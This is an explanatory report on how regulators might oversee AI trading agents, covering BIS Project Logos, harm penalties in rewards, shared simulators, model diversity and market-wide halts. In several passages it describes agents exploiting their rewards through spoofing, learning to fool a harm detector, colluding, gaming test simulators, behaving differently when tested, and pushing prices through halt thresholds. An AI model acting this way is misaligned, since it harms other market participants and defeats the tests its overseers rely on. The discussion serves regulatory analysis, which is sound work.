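The Bank's main experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare how these agents and rule-based managers divide money among assets under the same conditions, and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike.

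The project's BIS poster also lists two aims relevant to policy, examining whether the agents amplify stress and exploring interventions that change their behaviour. The BIS launched the project in June 2026, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November.

This design is well suited to studying herding. If managers that use the same language model all sell after the same headline, the researchers can change the model, the instructions or the information and see which change stops them from selling together. The design is less suited to finding agents that exploit their rewards, because the project focuses on how agents allocate money, whereas spoofing and the VWAP problem arise from how they place orders. Its agents are also language models, which may never have been trained with trading profit as a reward.

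### Changing the reward

Breeden's suggestion about objectives would add the public interest to the reward. In its simplest form, the agent receives its profit minus a penalty for harm:

$$r = \text{profit} - c \times \text{harm}$$

where $c$ sets how much the harm counts. The attraction is that this acts during training, before the agent has adopted a harmful strategy. A limit leaves the incentive in place, while a large enough penalty removes it.

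Harm is hard to measure. If the penalty depends on how much the market moves while the agent is trading, the agent can avoid it by not trading. The market maker that earned $500 a minute during market stress would lose $100 a minute if the penalty were $600 a minute, so it would do better to stop quoting. Many agents with this reward would withdraw when other traders needed them most, as the slower market makers partly did in May 2010.

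A better penalty would apply only to the movement that the agent causes. A developer can measure this in a simulator by running the same day with and without the agent, but can't do so in a live market. If the penalty is based on a detector, agents can learn to score well on the detector while other traders still lose heavily, as Byrd's agents did.

Firms also have little reason to adopt such a penalty on their own, because an agent with a penalty may earn less than a rival's agent without one. A regulator could require the penalty for all firms, but would then have to approve or at least inspect reward formulas, which firms guard closely.

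### Shared simulators

A firm can test its own agent, but usually has no copy of its rivals' agents. Regulators could run a simulator where several firms' agents trade with one another, which might reveal herding or collusion that no firm would see alone. Tools for this are becoming available. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents an open-source simulated market for language-model traders, with an order book, partly filled orders and dividends.

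The main objection is that an agent may pass the test because it has learned the simulator. If firms can submit agents as often as they like, they will keep the versions that do well in the simulator, however those versions would behave outside it. The operator could vary the simulated market and keep some scenarios secret. Some language models also behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden mentions in her speech.

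A shared simulator could also cause the problems it is meant to find. If every firm trains its agents in it, the agents may learn similar responses. They could also learn to collude if they keep learning while they trade with one another. Real firms train their agents separately, which is one reason to doubt the collusion experiments, but that reason would no longer hold if firms trained their agents together in the simulator. The operator could largely avoid both problems by using the simulator only for tests and accepting only frozen agents, which no longer learn.

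### Different models at different firms

Diversity among agents reduces the chance that many of them make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly selling 1,000 shares after a news report. If their mistakes are independent, they sell about 10,000 shares in total, usually within 3,000 of that figure. If they all use the same model and make the same mistake, they sell nothing nine times out of ten and 100,000 shares the tenth time. The average is still 10,000, but when the mistake happens, the market has to absorb all 100,000 shares at once.

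Variety may also make collusion harder, since Dou and colleagues found that using the same algorithm helped their agents to collude.

The main objections to a diversity rule are practical. A regulator would have to decide what counts as a different model, and products from different developers can still share training data and give similar answers. Telling a firm not to use the most accurate model because its rivals already do would make its decisions worse. A diversity rule also would not stop a single agent from exploiting its reward. Regulators could take the more modest step of collecting data on which models firms rely on, and asking for stronger safeguards where many firms depend on one.

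### Market-wide halts

Circuit breakers already stop trading after large price moves. In the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% normally triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares have tighter price bands, which US regulators introduced after the crash of May 2010.

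A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and to post new orders. The best evidence for halts is the five-second pause in May 2010, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. A halt also works whatever caused the fall, so regulators do not need to know whether an agent exploited its reward, copied others or sent orders by mistake.

But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a share trades at $94 and a halt begins at $93. An agent that sells now loses 20 cents a share to market impact. If it waits, it can sell at $94 if the price recovers, but it expects to get only $92 after trading resumes if a halt comes first. Selling now is better when the chance of a halt exceeds 10%. Without a halt rule, the agent could probably sell at about $93 as the price fell, so selling now would be better only if the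 chance of a further fall exceeded 20%. Each agent that sells early pushes the price closer to $93, which gives the others more reason to sell.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a major share index fell 5% and closed the market after it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index's fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days. However, the 5% and 7% thresholds were unusually close together, and prices might have fallen quickly anyway. In March 2020, US markets halted four times after 7% falls but did not close early, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect.

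Learning agents could strengthen this effect. An agent that has met many halts in training would learn how close to the threshold the price must be for selling to be profitable. An agent that has bet on a fall might learn to push the price through the threshold, if the halt frightened other investors into selling afterwards. Regulators could reduce both risks by making the trigger harder to predict. The 2010 pause was difficult to predict because it depended partly on stop orders that other traders could not see.

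Breeden has in mind a more selective tool that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. If it applied only to agents built on one model, human traders and other programs could keep trading. But exchanges would need to know which orders came from that model, and the codes that EU firms report identify the trading algorithm, not the model behind it. Switching off a model that many market makers use would also remove their bids while prices were falling. A safer version might block an agent's new sales in a falling market and leave its bids in place, though firms that needed to sell to reduce their risk would object.

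None of these halts would stop the VWAP agent or the colluding speculators, whose trades may never cause a sharp fall.

### Whether existing rules are enough

For years, UK authorities argued that AI was covered by technology-neutral rules, which set duties for a firm regardless of the kind of software it uses. The EU's broad definition of algorithmic trading takes the same approach. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) lists only two exceptions, for algorithms that only send an order to an exchange and those that process the trade afterwards. A firm cannot escape its duty to test by replacing a fixed program with a neural network, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite the rules for each new technique.

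The FCA still broadly takes this view. According to Legal 500, its chief executive told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers over AI and wanted to make full use of its existing ones. But it is changing what it asks of firms. It has published examples of good and poor practice from its testing work with them, and its rules on reporting major incidents will cover serious AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports could be particularly useful for trading agents, because a firm that catches its agent spoofing in a test currently has little reason to tell anyone.

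The Bank appears to have moved further. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a person to check every action is unrealistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after years of insisting that current rules were sufficient. Concern is growing in the US too. In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed manipulation by self-learning algorithms among the dangers of AI, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

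Supporters of the existing rules are right that a firm is responsible for its agent, however the agent works. But under the present standards, the firm can test for errors, overload and excessive orders without examining how the agent earns its reward. Without a new law, supervisors could ask for the reward formula, a test of whether the agent's profit depends on misleading others, and a new test whenever its behaviour changes materially. Collusion and herding are harder to address this way, because the market could still be unstable even if each firm's agent passed every test.
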